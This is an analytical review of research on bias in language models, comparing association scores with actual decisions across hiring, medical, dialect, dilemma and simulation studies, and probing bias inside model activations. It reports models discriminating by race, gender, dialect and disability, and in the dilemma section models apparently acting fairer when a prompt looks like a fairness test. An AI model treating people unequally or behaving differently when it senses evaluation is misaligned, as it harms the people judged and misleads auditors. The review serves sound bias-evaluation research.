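Transforming these limits back gives a correlation between about −0.59 and 0.79, so the true relationship could be strongly positive, strongly negative or absent. For the 80 combinations, the same method gives a range from about −0.16 to 0.28. A strong link between particular surnames and decisions therefore looks unlikely, but this range should be wider because combinations from the same model aren't independent observations.

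The correlation also depends on the units of the decision gaps. It is 0.20 if we measure the gaps in points and −0.19 if we measure them in standard deviations. The units matter because some models spread their scores much more widely than others. The standard deviation was about 1.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 37 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

Testing more models wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because the decision gaps hardly varied between models, leaving little for the association scores to predict. Abdullah X's published intervals are consistent with a true gap of zero in all eight models. If so, the differences between the estimated gaps are noise.

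The study shows that a strong association can occur with a negligible decision gap, as it did for Gemini, Claude, Mistral and Qwen. It doesn't show that associations fail to predict decision gaps in settings where such gaps exist.

The decisions were artificial and less messy than real applications, which probably helped the models decide fairly. The models had a scoring guide and four clear pieces of evidence, so there was little room for surnames to affect the scores. Gemini had the largest association gap, but its scores ranked the candidates almost exactly as the evidence did (a rank correlation of 0.996). Abdullah X removed the scoring weights from some prompts and moved names into the file details in others, and found no reliable gap between elite and common surnames in either case.

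Qwen gave candidates with elite surnames 2.7 points less than the same candidates without names, and candidates with common surnames 3.3 points less. The gap between elite and common surnames was small partly because Qwen marked both down, which a comparison of only those two groups can miss.

The association scores may be unstable too. In an exploratory phase with a somewhat different test, GPT-5.4 Mini had a gap of 16.6 points, compared with 40.8 in the main study. The cancelled repeat runs might have shown whether the scores are stable. The budget limit also ruled out a version set in an English-language context and a check on whether DeepSeek's results depended on the company hosting the model.

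### Medical stereotypes

In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) adapted the tests of Bai and colleagues to medicine. They tested ten models on 24 stereotypes about patients, staff and treatments. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two DeepSeek models and six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The average association score was 0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1. About 66% of decisions fitted the stereotype, giving an average decision score of 0.33 on the same scale.

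The two tests had similar averages but ranked the categories differently. Stereotypes about socioeconomic status had the second highest average association score of six categories, 0.56, but the lowest decision score, 0.12. In the test about health insurance, GPT-4o's decisions leaned slightly against the stereotype, although the association score was the highest possible. Religion had a low average association score, 0.18, but the highest decision score, 0.40. A developer who relied on the association scores would have checked decisions about socioeconomic status before decisions about religion, even though the decisions about religion were more biased.

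Jia and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to put medical urgency ahead of a patient's wealth, and that models treat religious requests as risky and refuse them. They didn't test either explanation. The difference may also come from the tasks, since refusing a patient's dietary request is very different from linking the patient's religion with unpleasant words.

They also tested the link directly, using regressions like the one for GPT-4. They write in their abstract that stronger associations "significantly predicted discriminatory choices", but in the regressions, stronger associations predicted lower odds of discrimination. For gender stereotypes in DeepSeek-Chat, a one-unit rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 0.055, which would lower a 50% chance to about 5%. The factors they report for race and healthcare systems were also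 well below 1, and they describe the results for GPT-4o, the only other model in this analysis, as highly consistent.

Jia and colleagues acknowledge this inverse relationship in the body of the paper. They think strong bias may trigger a model's safety training, while milder bias does not. This is possible, but the result for patient race is hard to square with it. GPT-4o's association for patient race was almost perfect (0.997), yet in the example they give, it still called the white patient adherent and the Black patient resistant. A simpler possibility is that they coded one of the variables backwards. In that case, the factor for gender would be about 18, a far stronger link than Bai and colleagues found. The reported figures fit either explanation, so this part of the study shouldn't count as evidence that associations predict discrimination until someone has checked the coding.

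Some of the tasks also barely involved a decision. One prompt asks for profiles of a white patient and a Black patient, then asks which of them "adherent" describes better, which is close to another word-pairing test. In a more realistic check, Jia and colleagues changed the demographic labels in anonymised hospital case reports, and GPT-4o's recommendations shifted in a discriminatory direction in 90% of cases. That result is worrying, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o's association scores would have predicted its decisions.

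### German dialects

Bui and colleagues' study of German dialects found the most consistent bias in decisions. They used 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, each with a translation into standard German. Both versions had the same content, which was unrelated to the writer's abilities. They also scrambled some of the standard German to check whether the models were only reacting to unusual spelling. Dialect produced stronger associations than the scrambled text for every trait except friendliness.

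Bui and colleagues report no correlation between the two tasks, but their published effect sizes allow a rough estimate of whether models with stronger associations also made more biased decisions. When we rank nine of the ten models on both tasks, using the results for dialect texts, the correlations are as follows. (GPT-5 Mini is missing because its published effect sizes don't match the scores in the text of the paper.)

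| Stereotype of dialect speakers | Rank correlation between tasks |
|---|---|
| Uneducated | 0.90 |
| Temperamental | 0.68 |
| Rural | 0.67 |
| Careless | 0.52 |
| Friendly | 0.17 |
| Closed-minded | −0.08 |

This supports the predictor view more than the surname study does, although with nine models only the figure for "uneducated" is clearly above zero. Model size may explain much of the pattern, since the larger model in each family usually had stronger associations and more biased decisions. A developer who knew only each model's size might therefore have predicted the decisions nearly as well as one who knew the association scores.

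The correlations also don't show the reversals on friendliness. Of the nine models, Qwen 2.5 72B associated dialect speakers most strongly with unfriendly words, but it was among the most likely to treat them as friendly in its decisions.

### Who supplies the evidence

The table compares the designs and results of the four studies.

| Study | Evidence about the people | Form of the decision | Decisions | Link with associations |
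|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | The model invents it | Give two people opposite options | Bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes | Positive in GPT-4 |
| Jia and colleagues | The model invents it | Give two people opposite options | 66% fit the stereotype | Negative as reported, possibly a coding error |
| Bui and colleagues | The model invents it after seeing a text or a dialect label | Give two people opposite options | Bias in 117 of 120 results | Mostly positive across nine models |
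| Abdullah X | The researcher supplies it | Score a candidate | Five of eight models pass the equivalence test | None detected |

In the three studies that found widespread bias in decisions, the model wrote the profiles before it made its choice, so an association could affect the decision by shaping the profiles. Bui and colleagues found that most models described writers of standard German with words such as "professor" and "researcher", and dialect writers with words such as "linguist" and "dialect". After describing one writer as a professor, a model could reasonably send that writer to the stall hiring psychiatrists. Similarly, GPT-4o justified calling the Black patient resistant by citing his "expressed distrust", a detail it had made up.

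Real applicants write their own applications, so a model that ranks them has less opportunity to invent details. But some uses resemble these tests. If an employer asks a model to summarise each interview before recommending someone, the model could exaggerate one applicant's strengths in the summaries and then rank the applicants fairly based on what the summaries say. A matched-pair test of the final ranking would miss this if the testers wrote the summaries themselves.

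Forced comparisons probably add to the bias. A model that has to assign one person to the management workshop and the other to the wedding workshop can't treat them alike, but in the surname study a model could give both candidates the same score. Bai and colleagues found less bias in GPT-4 when it considered one person at a time. Bui and colleagues found less when models could answer "none" or "both", though most of the bias remained significant.

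The three studies that found widespread bias used both invented evidence and forced comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the studies comes from each. The studies also tested different social groups and different models. Newer models alone probably don't explain the difference, since GPT-5 Mini's decisions in the German study were among the most biased.

A better test of prediction would have the same models make several kinds of decision, some based on full applications and others on very little evidence, and would measure the relevant associations in separate conversations. That would produce the mixture of fair and unfair decisions that these four studies lack. Comparing more models would also help. With 50 models, the margin of error for a correlation near zero would be about ±0.28, compared with about ±0.7 for eight. *Investigating Implicit Bias in Large Language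 Models* applied tests like those of Bai and colleagues to more than 50 models and found that newer or larger ones weren't reliably less biased.

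## Whether a fair test result holds under new prompts and settings

According to the predictor view, a model's decisions can become unequal when conditions change, and its associations show where this will happen. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. If decisions shifted unpredictably whenever an employer reworded a prompt, no fair result could be relied on to hold, but association scores wouldn't help anyone find the unequal decisions.

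### Stating an identity or hiding it in a puzzle

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested whether models decide differently when they have to infer a person's race and gender than when the prompt states them. They used 100 everyday dilemmas with two options each. In one, a teacher has seen a close friend and fellow teacher bullying students, and must choose whether to report the friend or stay silent. Three annotators marked which option was better for the person described (here, the bully), regardless of whether it was right.

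Each model first answered the dilemmas without any demographic information. Then the prompt introduced four people, A to D, and asked what should happen if A, for example, were the bully. One version of the prompt stated everyone's race and gender, while the other gave clues, such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian", that together had only one solution.

The researchers counted how often the model changed its first answer:

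against rate = switches away from the option that benefits the person / dilemmas where the model first chose that option

in-favour rate = switches to the option that benefits the person / dilemmas where the model first chose the other one

Suppose that in 35 of the 100 dilemmas, a model first chooses the option that benefits the person. If it switches away from that option in 4 of the 35 when the person is a Hispanic woman, the against rate is 4/35, or 11.4%. If it switches to that option in 6 of the other 65, the in-favour rate is 6/65, or 9.2%. The net score is 9.2 − 11.4 = −2.2 points.

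Shafiei and colleagues tested 14 models but left one out of the averages because it refused most of the questions with stated identities. When the puzzle replaced the labels, the average against rate rose by 4.4 points and the in-favour rate by only 0.9. They conclude that models behave fairly when a prompt looks like a fairness test and less fairly when it doesn't. The models identified race and gender correctly more than 90% of the time, and leaving out the failures didn't change the result, so misread puzzles don't explain it.

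The two rates have different denominators, which makes the result look more one-sided than it is. The against rate is a share of the dilemmas in which the models first chose the option that benefited the person, about 35% on average, and the in-favour rate is a share of the rest. The 4.4-point rise in the against rate is about 1.5 extra decisions against the person per 100 dilemmas, and the 0.9-point rise in the in-favour rate is about 0.6 extra decisions in the person's favour. The net change is roughly one more decision against the person per 100.

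### A loss for every group

The table gives average net scores. A positive score means the model's answers were more favourable to the group than its answers when it had no demographic information.

| Group | Identity stated | Identity in a puzzle | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | +3.9 | +0.3 | −3.6 |
| Black | +1.9 | −1.4 | −3.3 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | −5.1 | −5.0 |
| Muslim | +2.2 | −0.9 | −3.1 |
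| White | +2.8 | −0.1 | −2.9 |
| Men | +0.5 | −2.7 | −3.2 |
| Women | +2.8 | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| Non-binary people | +3.1 | −0.5 | −3.6 |

Every group lost, including white people and men, so the loss itself isn't a decision gap. The best evidence of unequal treatment is the difference between white and Hispanic people, which grew from 2.9 points to 5.0. The difference between white and Black people grew only from 0.9 to 1.3, and women's lead over men shrank from 2.3 to 1.8.

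The results also varied between models. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and (very slightly) Qwen3 235B became more favourable on average when the identity was in a puzzle. Even for Hispanic people, 8 of the 13 models became less favourable and 5 became more favourable. The shift was consistent enough across models to pass a significance test only for women, towards whom 11 of the 13 became less favourable. With eight groups tested, at least one result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in six if the tests were independent.

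A decision against the person described can be a good one, because that person plays a bad role in 64 of the 100 dilemmas. For example, if a model switches from staying silent to reporting a bully, the switch counts against the bully, but most people would prefer the new answer. The switch is a problem only because the bully's race or gender shouldn't have affected the answer.

### The work of solving the puzzle

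A puzzle hides the label, but it also gives the model more to do. To separate these effects, Shafiei and colleagues gave six models equally hard puzzles about people's favourite numbers and letters, and used first names such as Jamal and Emily to convey race and gender. If the extra work of solving a puzzle caused the drop, the drop should have appeared here too.

For three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 VL 8B), the harmless puzzles reproduced 85% to 100% of the drop. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, they reproduced 19% and 33%. Grok 4.1 moved in the opposite direction. The researchers conclude that most of the effect comes from extra reasoning in the small models and from hiding the label in the leading ones.

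Gemini's other results make this conclusion less secure. Its net score was +11.4 when the prompt stated people's identities. When the prompt used names instead, the score was −17.5 without a puzzle and +10.4 with a puzzle about numbers and letters. Adding an irrelevant puzzle moved the score by about 28 points, while the effect that the control was supposed to explain was only about 3 points.

Names are also closer to what a model would see in a real application. When names replaced the labels, the net score fell in 9 of the 14 models and rose in 5. In the published figures, the correlation between a model's change with names and its change with puzzles is about 0.32, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with 14 models. A developer who tested one way of hiding an identity would therefore have little basis for predicting how the model responds to another. GPT-OSS-20B's score, for example,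 rose by 2 points with puzzles and fell by 25 with names.

Even the wording of the question mattered. Shafiei and colleagues rephrased the question in three ways for 20 of the dilemmas, and the net score of Google's Gemma 2 9B ranged from −29.7 to +13.4. The small sample probably explains some of that range, but the range is much larger than the effect of hiding the label.

These results are good evidence that a fair result with one prompt may not hold with another. They are weaker evidence that models behave well because they recognise a fairness test. If training had taught models to be careful only when they see a demographic label, the models with the most safety training should have had the most to lose when the label disappeared. The researchers expected this, but found that those models had slightly smaller drops. (They rated the amount of training on a rough three-point scale, so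 this isn't conclusive.)

### Whether associations showed where the losses would be

Shafiei and colleagues also took a measurement that resembles an association score. They asked the models whether each of the four people could be the one described, for example as a "friend bullying students", and recorded how often the answer was yes for each group. When the prompt stated people's identities, the average rate of yes answers for the bad roles was 61.5% for both Hispanic and white people, higher than for any other racial or religious group.

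This association did not predict the later losses. Hispanic people lost the most and white people the least, although the association would have predicted about equal losses for the two groups. The models accepted women in bad roles less often than men or non-binary people, yet women lost slightly more than either group.

This comparison is rough, and it does not come from the study itself. It covers only a few groups, and some models said yes so often that their answers could show little difference between groups. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, accepted every racial and religious group in the bad roles at least 95% of the time. A test of covert associations might have given a better warning, but the study's only measurement of this kind would not have been useful as one.

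### Choosing one of two candidates

The dilemmas are very different from hiring decisions. Rozado (2026) wrote *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He asked 20 models to choose between two candidates with different qualifications or circumstances, then swapped the gender labels on the two profiles and asked again, so that neither gender had the better record overall.

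Most models chose women slightly more often than men for favourable outcomes, such as promotions, university places and loans, but chose men and women about equally for unfavourable ones, such as layoffs and evictions. An auditor who tested only layoffs could therefore have passed a model that favoured women for promotion. Most models showed no significant difference by ethnicity. A very small difference appeared when Rozado pooled the favourable decisions of all the models, but it disappeared when he removed the line that stated each candidate's ethnicity.

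Removing the line that stated gender reduced women's advantage but didn't eliminate it, probably because the names still indicated gender. Rozado therefore recommends hiding demographic information, whereas Shafiei and colleagues warn that models become less fair when the label disappears. But in both studies, women did worse without a label. Rozado compares women with men and so counts a smaller advantage for women as an improvement, while Shafiei and colleagues compare how the model treats women with how it treated them before, and so count it as a loss. A claim that fairness changed with the prompt is therefore unclear unless it specifies the comparison.

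The small advantage for women also counts against forecasting gaps in decisions from associations. A developer who relied on the usual association of men with careers would have predicted an advantage for men. Rozado didn't measure the associations of his 20 models, so some of them might not have had this one, but the result fits Törnberg's finding that models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined but slightly more hireable.

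Models also seem to show a stronger preference when they compare people directly than when they assess them separately, whichever group they favour. Rozado describes an earlier study in which models preferred résumés with women's names when comparing two candidates, but came closer to treating them equally when assessing each résumé separately. Bai and colleagues found that comparisons brought out more bias against marginalised groups in GPT-4.

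### The order of the names

The order of the candidates markedly affected the models' choices. When the outcome was favourable, most of the models Rozado tested tended to choose whoever came first in the prompt.

A test can hide this effect by putting each candidate first equally often. Suppose a model chooses the first candidate 60% of the time and has no other preference between Julia and Ben. If each comes first in half the pairs, each wins half the time, and the decision gap is zero. But if an employer lists applicants alphabetically by first name, Ben comes first in every pair and wins 60% of the time.

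With realistic names the effect would be smaller but could still favour one group. If men came first in 80% of an employer's pairs, they would win 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time, 12 points more often than women. The model in this example isn't responding to gender, so this is closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment. Even a perfect measurement of its associations with men and women wouldn't reveal this gap. The employer could find it by checking who gets chosen and fix it by shuffling the list.

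### Playing a person instead of judging one

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, changed the setting by asking the model to act as a member of a group. For each gender, ethnicity and political outlook, a model wrote 100 characters, each with a name, a background and a personality. It then made choices as each character, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood or whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber.

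The researchers measured the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of a given choice:

demographic parity difference = highest group's rate − lowest group's rate

If 70% of female characters, 60% of non-binary characters and 45% of male characters evacuate, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is 25 points. This measure is never negative, and chance alone makes it fairly large. With six ethnic groups of 100 characters each and a true evacuation rate of 50% in every group, the difference would average about 13 points. Li and colleagues therefore simulated results from a model with no disparities, and counted a difference as significant only if it exceeded 95% of the simulated differences.

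They also measured the association openly by asking the models which group a person who had evacuated most likely belonged to, with "unknown" as a possible answer. Across the six models tested, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, the more advanced ones showed less bias when asked directly but more in the role-play, where nearly every combination of group and situation produced significant differences. Someone who compared the models by their direct answers would have misjudged how they behaved in the role-play.

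But a difference between characters isn't the same as unfair treatment. If women evacuate more often than men in real life, a simulation that shows this is partly accurate. Li and colleagues compared their results with studies of real behaviour and found that the simulated differences ran in the same direction but were much larger. A city that used such simulations to plan an evacuation could therefore misjudge how many men would leave. Because nobody in the simulation receives or loses anything, we still can't infer from it how the same model would choose between a real man and a real woman.

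The method also encourages stereotyping. When the model wrote a character for the flood, its instructions were to include how likely this person would be to evacuate, so the later "decision" could follow from that description. As in the decision tests of Bai and colleagues, the model based its decision on evidence it had made up.

### Stereotypes about groups that don't exist

All of these studies concern real groups, which appear often in a model's training text. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Princeton and the University of Chicago invented four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, so that the training text could contain no stereotypes about them. They adapted a game that psychologists had already run with people.

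The model fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city, one at a time, choosing each time from one applicant per group. The jobs are of four types, based on how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Examples are doctor, lawyer, childcare aide and janitor. The goal is to make as many successful hires as possible, and after each choice the model is told whether the person succeeded. In fact, every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

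Suppose the model gives the first doctor's post to a Tufa applicant, who succeeds. When a similar post comes up, there is some evidence that a Tufa can do the job and none about the other groups. If the model chooses a Tufa again, it will probably get another success but still no evidence about the rest. Repeating the choice doesn't change the expected number of successes in the game, which is 36 in 40 whichever applicants the model picks, but the Tufa end up as doctors and perhaps the Weki as janitors.

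Wu and colleagues measured this sorting with entropy, which describes how evenly a group's members are spread over the four types of job:

entropy of a group = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of its hires in each type of job

stratification score = 2 − average entropy of the groups

If each group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, its entropy is 2 and the score is 0. If each group works in only one type of job, the entropy is 0 and the score is 2. The games gave these average scores:

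| Who chose | Stratification score |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Leading models in the study, on average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without step-by-step reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, and these rarely divide evenly. A score of 1.39 would result if each group had about 85% of its hires in one type of job and 15% in another. Newer and larger models generally sorted the groups more strictly than their predecessors. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that better models "draw more precise inferences about past outcomes".

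A model might still have slightly preferred some of the invented names. Wu and colleagues checked this by comparing 30 runs of the game for each model and prompt. A fixed preference would have put the same groups in the same jobs each time, but the patterns usually varied from run to run about as much as they did among people. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. Its patterns were more consistent without step-by-step reasoning, so the names or the applicants' order may have influenced its choices somewhat.

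The other models' stereotypes came mostly from the game, so an association test run before the first vacancy would have found little or nothing, however good the test was.

Ordinary tests of decisions would also have missed the problem. In a matched-pair test with no history of earlier hires, nothing would lead the model to prefer a Tufa to a Weki. Even the total results of many complete games could look fair. If each group became doctors in a quarter of the games and janitors in another quarter, the averages would be equal even though each city was segregated. To detect the segregation, a tester has to run the whole sequence of decisions and examine each run separately.

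Stereotypes form unusually easily in the game because group membership is the only thing that distinguishes the applicants and almost every hire succeeds. When the researchers lowered the chance of success to 10%, the models tried more groups and sorted them less, though in most cases still more than random assignment would. Adding diversity to the stated goal reduced the sorting most. With real applications, qualifications would give the model other reasons for its choices. The result is most relevant to systems that use records of past hires in later decisions. An employer with such a system could monitor what it does, or repeat the association test every few months to see whether new associations had formed.

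### How to test the forecast

There is good evidence that fair results can fail under new conditions. The order of names, the wording of a question and feedback from earlier hires all changed what models did. But many of these changes affected every group, or went in different directions in different models, so they don't show that every model with a fair result would treat disadvantaged groups unequally under other conditions.

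These studies give hardly any support to the claim that associations show where failures will occur. The association-like measurement in the dilemma study didn't match the losses, the open questions about evacuation were misleading, and no measurement could have predicted the stereotypes in the hiring game. But the studies don't refute the claim either, because testing it would require measuring covert associations first and then using them to predict what would happen, and none of the researchers did that.

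A study could start with 30 models and 40 kinds of decision, such as choosing a tenant or approving leave. The researchers would measure the relevant associations in separate conversations, then run a matched-pair test of each decision with one plain prompt. Before testing new prompts, they would publish a forecast for every combination of model and decision, giving the probability that a gap above some fixed size will appear under the new prompts and the group it will favour. Other people should write the new prompts, so that nobody can design them around the stereotypes in the association test. Some prompts might use names instead of labels, compare candidates side by side or add details about the employer.

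We can grade the forecasts by their squared error. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a gap and a gap appears, the error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If no gap appears, it is 0.2² = 0.04. In the earlier invented example, 200 of 1,000 uses had a gap. A forecaster who knew only this would say 20% every time and have an average error of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Using the weaker association test would reduce the average error only to about 0.156, while using the stronger test would reduce it to about 0.118.

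Forecasts based on association scores should also be more accurate than forecasts based on the plain matched-pair test. A model that slightly favours Ben with the plain prompt may well favour him more with a harder one, and a developer who has run that test knows this without measuring associations. The scores would be worth collecting if they improved the forecasts for decisions that had looked fair, since those are the cases where, according to the predictor view, they should give a warning.

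## How a model can hold an association without acting on it

A forecast of this kind could succeed without explaining why some strong associations go with equal decisions. To explain this, researchers have to look inside the model. A language model processes text in steps called layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. The activations at the last layer determine which word comes next.

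### Information present and information used

To check whether a model's activations contain an applicant's gender, researchers can train a probe, a small separate program that predicts the gender from the activations alone. If the probe is nearly always right, the information is present, but the model's decision may not depend on it. For example, a model that might have to begin a reply with "Dear Julia" needs to retain the name whether or not it uses the name in its decision.

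Suppose, as a great simplification, that a model stores two numbers about each applicant: *q* for qualifications, and *g*, which is 1 for Julia and 0 for Ben. It then computes:

score = *q* + *c* × *g*

A probe can recover *g* perfectly whatever the value of *c*. If *c* is 0, the model has the information but doesn't use it. If *c* is −0.5, Julia loses half a point. We can't reliably tell which is true by looking at many applicants, because if the women in the sample have less experience, *g* will correlate with lower scores even when *c* is 0. Instead, we can intervene by changing *g* inside the model while leaving *q* alone, and see whether the score changes.

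A matched-pair test is an intervention too, but on the prompt, so it shows only the total effect of the name. Imagine that an association costs Julia half a point in the middle layers, and that tuning has added a correction that gives it back later:

score = *q* − 0.5*g* + 0.5*g*

The decision gap is zero, just as it would be if the model ignored gender. But if a prompt failed to trigger the correction, Julia would lose half a point, which would not happen in a model that ignored gender. To tell the two models apart, someone has to block the correction and see whether her score changes.

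### Race in admissions decisions

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, carried out this kind of intervention on two small tuned models, Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They gave the models an applicant's name, grades, number of campus clubs and number of strong recommendation letters, and asked whether a university should admit the person. Gemma's answer was yes for 62% of applicants with white-sounding names and 50% of those with Black-sounding names.

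To measure the bias, the researchers assigned each set of qualifications to applicants of four races, counted the model's yes as 1 and no as 0, and took the standard deviation of the four answers. The bias score is 100 times the average of these standard deviations. It is 0 if race never changes the answer and 50 if the model always accepts applicants of two races and rejects those of the other two. Gemma's score was 13.5 at first and rose to 19.6 when the researchers added an instruction not to discriminate. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) contrasts such instructions with methods that remove a model's ability to represent identity at all.

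Nguyen and Tan next searched for the part of the activations that carries race to the decision. They took pairs of applications and replaced part of one applicant's activations with the other's:

new activations = first applicant's activations outside *R* + second applicant's activations inside *R*

Here *R* is a set of 500 directions among the 2,048 that Gemma uses. A program adjusted *R* until this exchange had the same effect on the answer as swapping the names in the prompt. On new applications, the best *R* for admissions reproduced the effect of a swap 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. The exchange shows that what is in *R* changes the answer, whereas a probe could have shown only that race was present there. Names differ in more than race, so *R* may also carry things like social class.

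To correct the bias, the researchers replaced each applicant's values in *R* with the average across races. Gemma's bias score fell from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring. Deleting *R* worked even better for admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone. Deleting 500 random directions had the same effect, giving a perfect bias score of 0. An intervention can equalise decisions by breaking the model, so researchers have to check how many people the model still accepts.

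They then took directions learned from admissions and tried the averaging method in three new settings.

| New setting | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring instead of admissions | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4 points |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37 points |
| Admissions, with race stated and no name | 22.3 | 4.8 | +21 points |

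The correction carried over successfully only to hiring, a different decision in similar wording. When the original decision was laid out as a bulleted list, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. With race stated, averaging all of the layer's activations worked about as well as averaging *R*, so the improvement had little to do with the directions for race.

These are small models, and Nguyen and Tan chose prompts that produced a bias to study. The method also worked less well on Llama, where it reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring. The results show that race can affect a decision through an identifiable part of the activations, but they don't show that the same part has this effect under every prompt.

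### How tuning changed hiring decisions

The effect of tuning itself is easier to study, because some companies release both the untuned and tuned versions of a model. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models, 20 of them tuned, on 177 American occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two résumés with different qualifications. Each résumé stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. A regression separated the effect of identity from that of qualifications.

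The researchers also compared each of ten tuned models with its untuned version. "Tuning" here means all the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, including preference tuning. The table shows how much more or less often models selected a candidate than an otherwise identical man, white candidate or candidate without a disability.

| Candidate | All 20 tuned models | Matched pairs, before tuning | Matched pairs, after tuning |
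|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +13% | +3% | +13% |
| Black | +8% | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled | −6% | −3% | −8% |

An advantage of 13% means that a woman competing with an otherwise identical man for one job gets it about 53% of the time. All 20 tuned models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but they differed on disability.

Tuning enlarged all three effects, but it also made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. The untuned models chose almost at random, so they couldn't favour anyone much. Relative to the weight on education, the advantage for women rose only slightly after tuning, from the equivalent of 1.2 extra years to 1.3, and the disability penalty fell from 1.6 years to 0.9. Wang, Shen and Thaler are right that tuned models give identity more weight, but much of the increase came with a general improvement at the task.

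They also looked at where in the model the effects arise. They started with two white male candidates without disabilities, changed one label for the first candidate, and recorded how the activations changed at each layer. They then measured how far this change pointed towards the answer "1" (hire the first candidate) and away from "2", and subtracted the untuned model's result from the tuned model's.

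In Olmo-3-32B, an open model from the research institute AI2, the difference was close to zero for all three labels in the early layers, but the labels diverged in the later ones. By the last layer, tuning had moved the effect of "female" by 0.27 and "Black" by 0.44 towards hiring, and "disabled" by 0.08 away from it. Disability also had the least favourable shift, averaged over all layers, in the other two matched pairs.

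The model may already have information about identity in the early layers, where the value is near zero, but that information doesn't yet point towards either answer. At the last layer, the measurement is nearly the same as the model's final preference, so it was bound to resemble the hiring results. Because the researchers changed the prompt and read the activations without altering them, their result suggests where identity begins to affect the decision but doesn't show which activations are responsible. An exchange like Nguyen and Tan's would show that.

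### Decisions that run against the association

Hofmann and colleagues found negative associations with African American English that survived human-feedback training, and Bai and colleagues found that models paired Black people with negative words. In the hiring results, most of the tuned models gave Black candidates an advantage, not the penalty one would expect from those findings, and tuning had increased that advantage. Tuning can apparently push decisions in the opposite direction from an association.

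This comparison is between studies, though. Wang, Shen and Thaler used mostly different models from Hofmann and colleagues and didn't measure associations. Their résumés also stated race openly, whereas Hofmann and colleagues conveyed it only through dialect. That last difference may matter most. In Nguyen and Tan's study, Gemma admitted more applicants with white-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. But when they replaced the names with a stated race, keeping the model and the range of qualifications the same, it admitted 57% of applicants described as Black and only 19% of those described as white.

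*Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) challenges the assumption behind many such tests that a name and a dialect are interchangeable signals of the same group. If they aren't, a model doesn't treat Black applicants in one consistent way that an association score could predict. It may favour people whose race the prompt states and penalise people whose race the prompt only suggests.

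### Black as a race and black as a colour

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) suggest why the cue matters. They compared Meta's Llama 3 70B before and after tuning. Some prompts asked the model openly whether it agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Others asked it to pair the words itself.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the stereotype when asked openly | 49.6% | 8.1% |
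| Made the stereotyped pairing (50% is neutral) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Tuning therefore reduced the open bias but increased the hidden one. But when the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the tuned model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time, a slight bias against the stereotype.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the tuned model was treating "black" as a colour, so the word did not trigger the model's learned caution about race. To test this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, they copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing prompts into a question about whether a blank referred to race or colour. Activations from the tuned model pushed the answer towards colour, while those from the untuned model left race and colour about equally likely.

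The researchers then took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the pairing prompts. Stereotyped pairings fell from 97% to 71%, and the insertion worked best in the early layers. They also trained the model further on 431 examples, each pairing a prompt that used "black" and "white" ambiguously with a reply that treated them as referring to race. This lowered the figure to 42%. As a side effect, some versions of the model gave no clear choice in about 17% of their answers to another set of questions.

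Nguyen and Tan reduced bias by removing information about race, while Sun and colleagues reduced it by adding some. These results are compatible. Race directly affected Gemma's admissions decisions, so evening it out helped. In Llama's word pairings, recognising race seems to have triggered a correction, which would explain why adding information about race helped. Nobody can tell from a model's association score which remedy it needs.

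The main weakness of the study is that a pairing of "black" with "unpleasant" may be about colour. People call bad moods black without thinking of race. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial, which is reasonable for judging what a reader sees but poor for predicting how a model treats people. They didn't test any decisions about people, and the result with names suggests that the pairings might have misled them about such decisions. The same ambiguity affects some of Bai and colleagues' race tests, in which GPT-4 wrote "black" after "painful".

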